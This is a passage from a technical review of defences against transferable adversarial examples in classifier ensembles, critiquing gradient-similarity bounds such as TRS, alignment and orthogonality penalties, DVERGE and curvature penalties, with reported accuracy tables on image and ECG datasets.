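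The proof does not assume that the attacker computed δ from F alone, so the bound also covers an attacker who can see both models and searches for one perturbation that fools both. This makes the bound relevant to opposed boundaries, but it limits only the average over the data and guarantees nothing about a particular image.

With a cosine similarity of −1 everywhere, the square root is zero, but the denominator is still

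ℓ_min − εB − βε²

For example, let ℓ_min = 4, B = 2 and ε = 0.5. The denominator is then 3 − 0.25β, which reaches zero at β = 12. When β is 12 or more, the theorem allows every attack to transfer between two models whose gradients are opposed at every input. The table shows the bound for these values and an average loss of 0.1 for each model.

| β | S̄ = −1 | S̄ = 0 | S̄ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
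| 4 | 10.0% | 15.5% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 20.0% | 68.3% | no bound |
| 12 | no bound | no bound | no bound |

Going from identical to exactly opposed gradient directions improves the bound as much as reducing β by B/ε, which is 4 in this example. Longer steps make curvature more important. A full sign step on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74. At a cosine similarity of −1, the denominator is then about 0.52 − 3.03β, so the bound disappears once β reaches about 0.17. With orthogonal gradients, there is no bound at that length even if β is zero.

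The value of 4 for ℓ_min is also generous, because it means that neither model gives any wrong label a probability above 1.8% at any input in the data distribution. If either model misclassifies a single image in a ten-class problem, ℓ_min is at most log 10, about 2.3, because the highest of ten probabilities is at least one tenth. In the example with ε = 0.5, the bound at a cosine similarity of −1 would then disappear at β ≈ 5.2.

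Part of this weakness comes from the proof. With two classes, the loss for the wrong label falls only if the margin falls, which also raises the loss for the correct label. If the gradients are exactly opposed, no step can raise both models' losses to first order, so the term εB is unnecessary. Without it, the bound in the example would last until β = 16 instead of 12. The term βε² would remain because it accounts for curvature, which cannot be predicted from the gradients at x.

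### Similarity at every input

S̄ is the highest similarity at any input, so it equals 1 if the two gradients point the same way at even one input. In the oscillating example, the slopes are opposed along two thirds of the line and agree along the rest. S̄ is therefore 1, and the theorem applies to this pair as it would if the gradients agreed everywhere.

Training can lower the cosine similarity only at the inputs where it is computed, usually the training images and perhaps some points near them. A measured average of −0.9 on those images is not an estimate of S̄. Even the highest value over a million images could miss a small region between them where the gradients align, and an adversarial step can pass through such a region.

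According to the formula, a cosine similarity of −1 is better than 0. *TRS* still trains for orthogonal gradients, arguing that exactly opposed gradients would make the models contradict each other at x and disturb how they function. This is a practical concern about training and does not follow from the theorem.

### A lower bound that rarely applies

*TRS* also gives a lower bound on transfer. For a targeted attack that fails on F with probability α, the probability of transfer is at least

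(1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)]/(c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α)/(c_G + ε)]·√(2 − 2S̲)

Here η_F and η_G are the models' error rates on unaltered inputs, and S̲ is their lowest gradient similarity at any input. To make a model output the target label, the step must lower the loss for that label. The necessary change in loss divided by the length of the gradient is a negative number that measures how far the step must go against the gradient. c_F is this number at the input where F is easiest to fool, and c_G is this number at the input where G is hardest to fool. An allowance of βε²/2 for curvature raises c_F and lowers c_G, so the bound is weaker for less smooth models.

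The last term, which contains the similarity, is zero if the gradients always point the same way and largest if they are exactly opposed somewhere. *TRS* summarizes the bound as C − k·√(1 − S̲), with C and k positive, and concludes that similar gradients lead to more transfer.

However, C is often not positive. Suppose F and G are the same model, it makes no errors on unaltered inputs, and the attack always succeeds. Transfer is then certain. The similarity term vanishes, and the bound becomes (c_G − c_F)/(c_G + ε). The proof needs c_G + ε to be positive, and c_G cannot be greater than c_F when the models are identical, so the bound is zero or less. The theorem can guarantee some transfer only if G is easier to fool on its hardest input than F is on its easiest. The version for untargeted attacks has the same limitation.

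Even a positive lower bound does not limit how much transfer occurs. Opposed gradients reduce the amount that the theorem guarantees, but the actual amount can still be high. Only an upper bound can show that few perturbations fool both models.

An appendix to *TRS* argues, without using gradients, that accurate models should agree on attacked inputs. If each model has an error rate of at most e, and no set of images differs in probability by more than ρ between natural and attacked images, the two models disagree on at most 2e + ρ of the attacked images. But a successful attack that leaves the true class unchanged makes ρ close to 1, because the images that F gets wrong make up at most a share e of natural images and nearly all of the attacked ones. The bound then places almost no limit on disagreement, so it does not explain transfer.

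### Gradient size, alignment and loss variance

For short steps, we can predict the effect of a transferred attack from the gradients alone. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, replace the target model's loss by its straight-line approximation. If an attacker takes a step of Euclidean length ε along the gradient of a surrogate model, the target's loss changes by

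ε · g · s

where g is the length of the target's gradient and s is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. An attacker with access to the target could raise its loss by ε · g, so s is the fraction of that increase that transfers. At s = −1 the formula predicts a fall of ε · g. Cross-entropy loss cannot fall below zero, so this prediction must fail once ε · g is greater than the starting loss. Demontis and colleagues expect the approximation to hold for small perturbations, or for larger ones if the model has little curvature.

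They propose three measures. The first is the size of the target's gradient, which limits how much harm any short step can do. The second is the cosine similarity, which they call gradient alignment. The third is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input when the attacker retrains it on different samples of data. If this variance is large, the peaks of the loss that an attack finds may be specific to one training set and have little effect on the target.

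To test these measures, they trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, each with strong and weak regularization (a penalty that favours simpler functions). Targets and surrogates were trained on separate sets of 5,900 digits. Strongly regularized targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool than weakly regularized targets of the same kind. Strongly regularized surrogates also produced attacks that transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. Tests on Android malware supported the main findings.

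Gradient size predicted vulnerability poorly across different kinds of model. A weakly regularized logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable target. Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the ratio of the target's error under transferred attacks to its error under direct attacks. Demontis and colleagues describe alignment as only a relative measure of transfer, since the effect of a transferred attack also depends on the size of the target's gradient.

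The correlation between gradient alignment and transfer was found in ordinarily trained classifiers, not in pairs trained to have opposed gradients. Training a pair to have opposed gradients could lower the alignment by adding fine oscillations to one model, as in the invented example, while leaving that model's boundary almost unchanged.

Attacks on weakly regularized surrogates changed the digits less than attacks on strongly regularized ones. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to sudden changes in the loss, which create local peaks close to the original input. Their attack adjusts its step length by searching for the highest loss along the gradient, so it can stop at one of these peaks. The resulting perturbation may be too small to fool a smoother target.

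### Measured distances between boundaries

The distance between two models' decision boundaries is more informative about transfer than the gradients at the input. Tramèr and colleagues moved along a straight line from each test image in steps of 0.05 and recorded how far they got before each model's prediction changed. The inter-boundary distance is the difference between the two models' distances. They used three directions: toward the nearest test image of another class, toward an adversarial example for one of the models, and toward a random input that the same model assigns to another class.

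For most pairs of MNIST models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the image in all three directions. For two neural networks, the average distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64 from the image to the source network's boundary and 0.32 between the two boundaries. Adversarial training of the target raised the distance between the boundaries only to 0.63. The attack used perturbations of length 5, so it could cross the source network's boundary and usually had more than enough length left to reach the target's. Tramèr and colleagues call this overshooting the source's boundary, a different sense of the word from passing a turning point.

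These are averages, and they count only the first change of prediction on each line. They also depend on the models. When a support vector machine was the source, the inter-boundary distances in the adversarial direction were much larger, which the researchers attribute to how their implementation handles several classes. They did not report gradient similarity alongside the distances, so the experiment does not show how far apart the boundaries are at images where the gradients are opposed.

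They also counted how many perpendicular directions could fool a network. At most 1/α² perpendicular directions can each achieve at least a fraction α of the greatest possible first-order increase in the loss, so at most 25 can each achieve one fifth of it. With perturbations of length 5, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled one fully connected MNIST network, and an average of 25 of those also fooled another. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2.

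Each of these directions has a positive dot product with the source's gradient. If the target's gradient were exactly opposed, its dot product with each of them would be negative, so to first order none would transfer. A direction could transfer only if the target's loss fell at first and then rose further along it. Counting the directions that transfer between an opposed pair of models would directly test how much protection the opposition provides, and it would cover many more directions than the gradient alone.

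### Low transfer without opposed boundaries

A single perturbation can also make both models misclassify an input even when the two models' boundaries are far apart in one model's adversarial direction. Tramèr and colleagues created such a case with a linear and a quadratic model that distinguish 3s from 7s. On ordinary digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples with perturbations of length 4 transferred between the two models.

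The researchers then changed two central pixels in every image so that they had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Their product identifies the class perfectly, but no linear model can use it. The linear model continued to rely on the rest of the image, while the quadratic model learned to use the product. Ordinary gradient attacks fooled the linear model and changes to the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation transferred to the other model.

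Both models were still vulnerable to a combination of the two perturbations. If the perturbations affect different pixels and have lengths p and q, their combination has length √(p² + q²). When the lengths are equal, this is about 41% longer than either one, the same increase as for two linear models with orthogonal gradients. An attacker who can use a perturbation of that length can fool both models, even though attacks on one never transfer to the other.

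A transfer rate measured by attacking one model at a time is not a test for opposed boundaries, because such boundaries also rule out perturbations designed against both models.

### Curvature in a whole ensemble

If the first-order term is not enough, the obvious next step is to include the second-order one. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models*, do this for groups of networks that average their predictions. They start from a simpler, looser version of the theorem by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the smallest perturbation δ* that raises a quadratic loss by an amount c:

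c/g − 2νc²/g³ ≤ ‖δ*‖ ≤ c/|∇L · u|

Here g is the length of the gradient, ν is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and u is the direction of greatest curvature. The lower bound rises as ν falls, so less curvature guarantees a greater minimum distance. Zhao and colleagues say that the upper bound rises too, but that bound does not contain ν.

The lower bound is useful only when curvature is very low. In the earlier worked example, with c = 0.593, g = 0.2 and curvature ν = 4, the bound is about −349, while A's boundary is at a distance of 0.50. For these values of c and g, the bound is positive only if ν is below about 0.034. The theorem is a reason to prefer flatter models, but it does not show that any particular network is flat enough.

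The method adds two penalties to the training loss. The first is the squared change in each network's gradient over a short step along the sign of that gradient, which discourages curvature. The second is the cosine similarity between these changes in different networks, which encourages the networks to curve in different ways but does not directly measure how one network curves along an attack on another.

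In an exactly opposed pair, the second penalty can have the wrong effect. If A's sign direction is v, B's is −v, and the gradients change by H_A·v in A and by −H_B·v in B. The penalty is lowest when these two changes have a cosine similarity of −1, which means that H_B·v points in the same direction as H_A·v. Then if A's loss curves upward along the step, B's does too, as in the earlier worked example. The first penalty can prevent this by keeping the curvature small.

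Zhao and colleagues compared how attacks transfer among three networks after ordinary training, after their own training method, and after DEG, an earlier method that disperses the first-order gradients. Their score is the sum of the error rates of the two networks that the attack did not directly target. The table shows half of this score, which is the average error rate of those two networks.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary training | First-order dispersion (DEG) | Curvature penalties |
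|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.01 | 41.5% | 50.8% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.02 | 61.9% | 73.3% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.04 | 80.1% | 89.1% | 73.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 0.01 | 30.0% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 0.02 | 54.2% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 0.04 | 76.7% | 81.0% | 74.3% |

On CIFAR-100, dispersing the gradients increased transfer at every budget. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reduced transfer at the two smaller budgets and increased it at the largest. We would expect this reversal if the gradients at the image are informative only over short distances, though we cannot confirm the cause from the table. The curvature penalties reduced transfer in every row, but by much less at the largest budget.

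Most of the benefit seems to come from lower curvature rather than dispersion. Under a PGD attack on CIFAR-100 with ε = 0.01, the ordinary ensemble was 17.2% accurate. The dispersion penalty alone raised accuracy to 21.6%, and the two penalties together raised it to 64.5%. The method's developers ran these tests themselves, so the results are weaker evidence for the size of the gain than independent attacks would be.

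### Why diversity is hard to compute

Ideally, a defender would measure how differently two networks respond to the worst perturbation within the budget. *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* (ICML 2025) proves that computing this adversarial diversity exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The paper therefore uses a first-order approximation, in which gradient diversity is only one of several terms.

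A short calculation with squared error shows where the other terms come from. Let e_i be the error of model i's output at x and g_i the gradient of that output. Write ē and ḡ for the averages over the models. If the outputs were linear, the worst step of length ε would give model i a loss of (|e_i| + ε‖g_i‖)² and the ensemble a loss of (|ē| + ε‖ḡ‖)². The average loss of the individual models exceeds the ensemble's loss by the sum of three terms:

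- **Predictions:** mean(e_i²) − ē²
- **Gradients:** ε²·[mean(‖g_i‖²) − ‖ḡ‖²]
- **Both together:** 2ε·[mean(|e_i|·‖g_i‖) − |ē|·‖ḡ‖]

When two models have opposed gradients of equal length, ḡ is zero and the gradient term is as large as it can be for gradients of that length. The approximation then predicts that no step can increase the ensemble's loss, but a zero average gradient does not determine the curvature. In the earlier worked example, the average of the two models' losses along the step is 0.1 + 2t². Its slope at x is zero, yet both models misclassify the input at a distance of 0.6.

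## Ensembles trained to have orthogonal or opposed gradients

From 2019 on, several research groups tried to make ensembles harder to attack by adding a penalty on gradient similarity to the training loss. Some penalties push the gradients toward opposition and others toward orthogonality. The two aims differ even for linear models, where a step that harms one model helps an opposed model but has no effect on an orthogonal one.

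### Penalties on the angle between gradients

The gradient alignment loss of Kariyappa and Qureshi aims at opposition. It is

log Σ exp( cos(∇L_i, ∇L_j) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of models in the ensemble. The exponentials give the most weight to the largest cosine, so the penalty acts mainly on the most similar pair. With two models there is only one pair, and the penalty is simply their cosine similarity. Training minimizes the average cross-entropy loss of the models plus λ times this penalty. A larger λ separates the gradients more strongly but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

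Ordinary ReLU units pass no gradient for negative inputs, so many entries of the input gradient are zero and the penalty has little effect on the weights. Kariyappa and Qureshi instead used leaky ReLU units, which keep a small slope for negative inputs.

Three or more models cannot all have directly opposed gradients. If we scale each of k gradients to length one, the squared length of their sum is k plus the sum of the cosines between all k(k − 1) ordered pairs. A squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(k − 1). This limit is −0.5 for three models and −0.25 for five. Kariyappa and Qureshi used ensembles of five, so even perfect training would leave the gradients about 104 degrees apart, much closer to orthogonal than to opposed.

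Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, aimed at orthogonality. They wanted ensembles that stay accurate when new data differ from the training data, and did not design their method as a defence against attacks. They call two models f and g locally independent at x if a small move in the direction that raises g fastest leaves f unchanged. For a move of ε∇g, the change in f is

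f(x + ε∇g) − f(x) = ε(∇f · ∇g) + terms of order ε²

Ross and colleagues let ε shrink to zero, which leaves only the dot product, and then penalize the squared cosine of the two gradients. The terms they drop contain the curvature of f, which determines whether a longer step overshoots.

They also give a statistical reason for preferring orthogonality. If we add a very small amount of Gaussian noise to x, the correlation between the changes in f and g equals the cosine of their gradients. The mutual information, which measures how much one change reveals about the other, is

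−½ ln(1 − cos²)

The measure of dependence between two models is zero when their gradients are orthogonal and infinite when they are parallel or opposed. By this measure, models with exactly opposed gradients are as dependent as identical models, because the change in one determines the direction of the change in the other.

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, derived a target angle from the number of models. Suppose that the k gradients have equal length and every pair has cosine s. If it takes a step of length r to lower one model's score by a given amount, then on the straight-line approximation the shortest step that lowers all k scores by that amount has length

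r · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)s) )

For two models, this formula matches the one given earlier for a pair of linear boundaries. The length is r√k when the gradients are orthogonal and grows without bound as s approaches −1/(k − 1), so Dabouei and colleagues penalize the squared difference between each pair's cosine and that value. The target cosine is −1 (opposed gradients) for two models and approaches 0 (orthogonal gradients) as the ensemble grows.

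An attacker can usually change the ensemble's prediction by fooling only some of the models. Dabouei and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the bound. With three models at the target angle, the formula gives a distance of 2r for fooling any two of them, compared with 1.41r for orthogonal gradients. For any odd number of models, fooling a bare majority takes a step 41% longer at the target angle than with orthogonal gradients.

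Their second penalty makes the gradients equally long. Without it, an attacker who can see the ensemble could concentrate on the few models whose scores change fastest. They criticize the gradient alignment loss for ignoring gradient length and for not using the limit of −1/(k − 1), which they say makes training unstable. However, the alignment loss is lowest at the same symmetrical arrangement, so the two methods' aims are more similar than this criticism suggests.

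Dabouei and colleagues call the improvement in robustness certified. The theorem is exact for the gradient vectors, but it applies to the networks only under the straight-line approximation, which they justify by saying that deep networks behave linearly around their inputs.

### The assumption behind the penalties

Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, state the linearity assumption explicitly. Let f(x) be a model's confidence in the correct class and v a small perturbation. They assume that

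v · ∇f(x) < 0 if and only if f(x + v) < f(x)

so a perturbation lowers the confidence exactly when it points against the gradient. They say that this needs to hold only for most inputs and reasonable perturbations. In the earlier worked example of two opposed models with curved losses, it fails for model B at every distance beyond 0.1, where B's confidence falls below its starting value even though the step follows B's confidence gradient.

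Under this assumption, a perturbation can lower the confidence of every model only if it points against all their gradients at once. Adam and Speciel's gradient diversity rating is the share of all directions that do so, averaged over a set of images. If the angle between two gradients is θ, the share is

(180° − θ) / 360°

This share is 50% for two models with parallel gradients, 25% if the gradients are orthogonal, about 3% at a cosine of −0.98, and zero if they are exactly opposed. For three models, the share is zero if the gradients lie in one plane and surround the image, which requires the three angles between them to add up to 360 degrees. The angles don't have to be equal, so a penalty that pushes every pair toward the same cosine is stricter than necessary.

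Adam and Speciel give two examples of how the rating can be misleading. Three ordinary networks with orthogonal gradients have a rating of 12.5%, while three copies of one adversarially trained network have a rating of 50%. The copies may well be harder to fool, though. And an ensemble in which each model always predicts its own fixed class is useless, but its rating is zero because no perturbation fools all the models.

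They also expect separately trained models to have roughly orthogonal gradients without any penalty. This agrees with the average cosine of 0.02 that Liu and colleagues measured between the gradients of ImageNet networks. But on five small tabular datasets, Ross and colleagues found average squared cosines of 0.8 to 1.0 between the gradients of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their penalty reduced this to about zero on four of the datasets, and to 0.3 on the fifth when they split the data at random.

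Orthogonal gradients did not always make the models' errors independent. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the penalty reduced the average squared cosine to zero, but the correlation between the models' errors was still 0.9. The data for this test were split randomly, and every method was almost perfect, so there was little error to compare. In a harder test, Ross and colleagues trained on the half of the data closest to the origin and tested on points farther out. On radar data from the ionosphere, the error correlation fell from 1.0 to 0.2, and the area under the ROC curve, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.87 to 0.96. On three of the other datasets, the area changed by 0.01 or less.

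### Lower transfer between models

In 2018 experiments on MNIST with pairs of LeNets (small convolutional networks), the median transfer rate was about 17% for pairs with orthogonal Jacobians and 92% for pairs with parallel ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of the gradients of all the class scores. Gradient direction at the image was therefore a useful predictor of transfer in these networks, but this comparison provides no evidence about opposed gradients.

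Adam and Speciel found a similar relation in ensembles of three networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They trained some ensembles with gradient penalties and some without, then recombined the networks to obtain a range of diversity ratings. Ensembles with lower ratings tended to be harder to fool. Under PGD, however, this trend was clear only at small budgets, and at larger ones the attack usually succeeded regardless of the gradient training.

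An attack counted as successful only if it made all three networks predict the same wrong label. An ensemble that averages its members' outputs can be wrong even when they don't all predict the same wrong label, so the success rates probably understate its vulnerability. Because computing power was limited, the PGD tests used only 500 images, compared with 10,000 for FGSM.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested their ensembles only against transferred attacks. The attacker knew the training data and the architecture but not the weights, and made adversarial examples on a separately trained ensemble of five networks. The table shows each ensemble's lowest accuracy across five attacks and includes Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training for comparison.

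| Dataset and budget | Ordinary ensemble | Alignment loss | Ensemble adversarial training | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 85.7% | 96.9% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.7% | 16.9% | 42.5% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | 8.8% | 35.0% | 59.9% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.09 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 38.6% | 54.2% |

The alignment loss improved accuracy in every row, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.7 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points for MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 26 points at the smaller budget and less than 3 points at the larger one. Ensemble adversarial training, which uses images at the far end of an adversarial step, was more effective alone than the alignment loss alone in every row. Adding the alignment loss to it improved accuracy further in three of the four rows.

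These results show that the penalty can reduce transfer from an outside model, but not how the ensemble would fare against an attacker who computes the ensemble's gradients.

### One-step and many-step attacks

In 2021, *TRS* tested several ensemble defences against attackers with full access to the models. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10, with 50 steps for each PGD attack. AdaBoost trains models in sequence, giving more weight to examples that earlier models got wrong. ADP makes the models differ in the probabilities they give to incorrect classes, and DVERGE makes them differ in the features they rely on. The last three rows are versions of the paper's own method.

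| Ensemble | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Gradient alignment loss | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Cosine penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty and gradient length at the image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The ensemble trained with only a cosine penalty, which aims at orthogonal gradients, kept an accuracy of 56.1% after a single FGSM step with ε = 0.02, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero at ε = 0.01. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 0.01 is also allowed at 0.02, so the ensemble's worst-case accuracy at 0.02 was also zero. It appeared to resist FGSM only because the attack failed to find adversarial examples that existed within the allowed range.

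A full FGSM step with ε = 0.02 has a Euclidean length of about 1.11 for a CIFAR-10 image, while a PGD perturbation with ε = 0.01 has a length of at most 0.55. FGSM moved the image twice as far as PGD could have, but the ensemble often still classified the result correctly. The FGSM step may have overshot a region of errors, or started in a direction that became harmless after a short distance. *TRS* does not plot the loss along the steps for these images, so the table does not show which of these happened.

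Either explanation fits how the penalty works. A network can satisfy the penalty by bending its loss sharply near the training images, like the two models in the earlier example that oscillate around the same line.

The ensemble trained with the gradient alignment loss, which favours opposition, was slightly more accurate than the cosine-only ensemble under PGD, at 8.3%, and less accurate under FGSM. These results don't show that opposition works better than orthogonality, because the two ensembles differed in their penalties and possibly in other training settings. Both fell below 1% accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.02.

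The contrast was similar on MNIST. Under PGD with ε = 0.1, accuracy fell to 0.0% for the cosine-only ensemble and 4.1% for the alignment-loss ensemble, but was 93.0% for TRS. AdaBoost, which has no gradient penalty, had 1.9% accuracy.

### The TRS regularizer

TRS (short for "Transferability Reduced Smooth") combines two penalties for each pair of models F and G:

λ_a · |cos(∇L_F, ∇L_G)| + λ_b · max( ‖∇L_F‖ + ‖∇L_G‖ )

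Training adds the average of this expression over all pairs to the average cross-entropy loss. The first term uses both gradients at the training image. Because it takes the absolute value of their cosine, the penalty is lowest when the gradients are orthogonal, and a cosine of −0.5 receives the same penalty as 0.5. Exactly opposed gradients would give a pair the highest possible penalty from this term but the lowest possible alignment loss. *TRS* avoids opposed gradients because the models would contradict each other.

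The maximum in the second term runs over all points within a chosen max-norm distance of the image. At each training step, PGD searches for the nearby point where the two gradients are longest, and the penalty then shortens them there. The theorems on transfer require a small smoothness constant β, but *TRS* penalizes gradient length instead because β is hard to control directly. It argues that shorter gradients go with smaller weights, which also limit how fast the gradient can change.

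Limiting the length of a model's gradient protects the model whatever the angle between its gradient and those of the other models. If the gradient is no longer than G anywhere within the budget, a step of length t can raise the loss by at most G·t. For example, a two-class model with a starting loss of 0.1 reaches its boundary only after the loss has risen by 0.593. With ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, no step is longer than 0.55, so the model is safe if G is below about 1.07. This would be true even if the models were identical, so some of TRS's accuracy may come from models that are harder to fool individually.

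Comparing the three versions in the table separates some of these effects. Adding a penalty on gradient length at the image raised accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.01 from 0.0% to 15.7%. Moving that penalty to the worst nearby point raised accuracy to 50.5%. The second change addresses gradients that are short at the image but long a small distance away.

None of these versions has the smoothness penalty without the cosine penalty, so they don't show how much the cosine penalty adds. *TRS* reports that both terms contribute to robustness. Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results with a different method suggest that smoothness may matter more.

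Even the full method had considerable weaknesses. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 50.5% to 15.1% when the budget doubled to 0.02, which is still below the usual 8/255 (about 0.031). A single ResNet-18 that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with short FGSM steps had 45.4% accuracy at 8/255, although the architecture and test setting were different. On MNIST, the EAD attack, which balances the size of the perturbation against its effect, reduced the accuracy of TRS to 1.4% in its strongest setting.

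A later paper, *Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense*, applies the TRS upper bound on transfer to a network that draws new random parameters each time it receives an input. It argues that a perturbation made for one draw may not work on the next. Spiking units communicate through discrete pulses, so it is unclear whether the network has the finite smoothness constant that the bound requires.

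### Different predictions away from the image

Other methods, such as ADP, encourage diversity without measuring gradients. ADP does so by diversifying the models' predictions on training images. Dabouei and colleagues object that the gradients of these predictions may still point in similar directions, so an attacker with full access can use them to fool all the models at once. The *TRS* test supports this objection: ADP's accuracy was 58.8% under FGSM and 9.0% under PGD with half the budget.

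Ross and colleagues illustrate the same limit with small two-dimensional datasets that have gaps between the groups of points. They compared their gradient penalty with negative correlation learning, a 1999 method that discourages models from making the same errors on the training data but does not act on their input gradients. With a weak negative correlation penalty, the two models had identical boundaries, and with a strong one, one model did no better than random guessing. Only a carefully chosen intermediate strength gave accurate models with different boundaries, and even then the boundaries differed among the training points rather than in the gaps. The gradient penalty produced nearly perpendicular boundaries that also differed in the gaps.

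D-BAT, a method from 2022, acts more directly on how models behave away from the training data. It trains each new model to agree with the earlier ones on the training data and to disagree with them on a separate set of unlabelled inputs. Like the method of Ross and colleagues, it mainly aims to improve predictions on data that differs from the training data. It makes the models' predictions differ rather than their gradients at a point, but it doesn't require the unlabelled inputs to lie within the perturbation limit set for an attacker.

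DVERGE does use inputs within a budget. For two training images x and s and one of the ensemble's networks, it searches for an altered copy z of s that the network represents in nearly the same way as x:

minimize ‖f(z) − f(x)‖² subject to ‖z − s‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the output of one hidden layer, which DVERGE picks at random. Although z still looks like s to a person, it has the features of x to this network. DVERGE then trains the other networks on z so that they learn not to depend on the features that misled the first.

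Unlike a gradient penalty, DVERGE's training loss depends on how the other networks behave after a finite step, because the altered image can be anywhere within the budget, including its edge. This may be why DVERGE kept 37.1% accuracy under PGD in the *TRS* test, compared with 8.3% for the alignment loss. But DVERGE also resembles adversarial training, which could account for the difference even if the networks were not diverse.

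### Features that vary independently

The penalty that Wiedeman and Wang used on MNIST to make two networks' features less linearly related is, apart from small constants,

−log(1 − R²)

This has the same form as the mutual information that Ross and colleagues derived, but uses a correlation between features instead of the cosine between gradients. The cosine describes how two outputs change together under very small noise, while R² describes how the features change together over the larger distances between real images.

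Wiedeman and Wang also combined this penalty with DVERGE. They trained some pairs of networks with the penalty and some without it, then continued training both groups with DVERGE. Adversarial examples transferred less between networks in the pairs that had started with different features.

In another experiment, they built an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, with two separate paths through its narrowest part. A penalty kept the information in the two paths different. They attacked the two paths' reconstructions at once and counted a prediction as correct if a classifier recognized at least one of them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this design resisted FGSM and PGD better than an ordinary autoencoder at every budget tested. The gap grew as they separated more of the layers.

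Unlike most transfer experiments, this one used perturbations designed against both paths. The scoring favours the two-path design, because that design has two chances to produce a recognizable image. Accuracy still fell as the perturbation budget grew, so both paths could fail on the same input.

### Electrocardiograms

Wiedeman and Wang's *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) extended the feature penalty to larger networks that classify electrocardiograms. Each ensemble averages three networks. To save memory, they trained the networks one after another and compared each new network's features with saved features from the earlier ones. They also compressed the features with a new random projection at every training step, so that a network could not satisfy the penalty by changing only a fixed part of its features.

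Their second method divides the signal by frequency. One network receives the full recording, and the other two each receive the output of one of two complementary filters. A network cannot respond to a change in frequencies that its filter removes, so its input gradient contains only the frequencies it receives. If the filters do not overlap, the gradients of the two filtered networks are orthogonal at every input. A cosine penalty cannot guarantee this, since training applies it only at particular inputs.

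The first version of the study tested these methods on single-channel recordings from the PhysioNet 2017 competition, with four classes. Under 20-step PGD with ε = 50 on the scale of the recordings, the ordinary ensemble was 21.1% accurate. Feature decorrelation raised this to 31.7%, frequency partitioning to 48.3% and the two together to 50.2%. All four ensembles were between 87% and 89% accurate on unaltered recordings. With ε = 10, decorrelation alone did not improve accuracy, which was 65.5% compared with 66.6% for the ordinary ensemble.

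A later version added adversarial training, DVERGE and a second dataset, CPSC 2018, which has twelve-channel recordings and nine classes. The table shows accuracy on CPSC 2018 under PGD.

| Ensemble | Unaltered | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3% | 41.5% | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| Feature decorrelation | 79.7% | 38.5% | 21.9% | 2.0% |
| Frequency partitioning | 79.8% | 35.7% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
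| Decorrelation and partitioning | 80.3% | 44.8% | 31.8% | 12.7% |
| DVERGE | 78.4% | 47.3% | 31.0% | 12.4% |
| Adversarial training | 58.4% | 49.6% | 37.3% | 16.9% |
| Decorrelation and adversarial training | 58.1% | 46.5% | 37.4% | 11.9% |

Used separately, decorrelation and partitioning both did worse than the ordinary ensemble at every budget in the table. Partitioning should have made the gradients of two of the three networks orthogonal or nearly orthogonal at every input, but the ensemble was still easier to fool than the ordinary one. Combining the two methods helped, raising accuracy by about 8 percentage points at ε = 0.05. Adversarial training gave the highest or nearly the highest accuracy at each budget, but lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by about 22 points.

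Wiedeman and Wang call adversarial training and DVERGE gradient-based methods. Both use gradients to create altered training examples, and neither penalizes the similarity of two models' gradients. They describe their own methods as "orthogonal" to these, meaning that the two kinds can be combined. The results therefore do not test ensembles trained to have orthogonal or opposed gradients, although the partitioned networks come close to doing so.

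They suspect that decorrelation needs a larger feature layer when there are more classes, because the features have to differ between networks and still identify the class. They suggest that DVERGE did little on the PhysioNet recordings because, with only four classes, it often paired two recordings of the same class. Frequency partitioning did best against a smoothed attack restricted to low frequencies. At ε = 50, it scored 56.9%, compared with 22.4% for the ordinary ensemble, probably because at least one network never received most of the perturbation.

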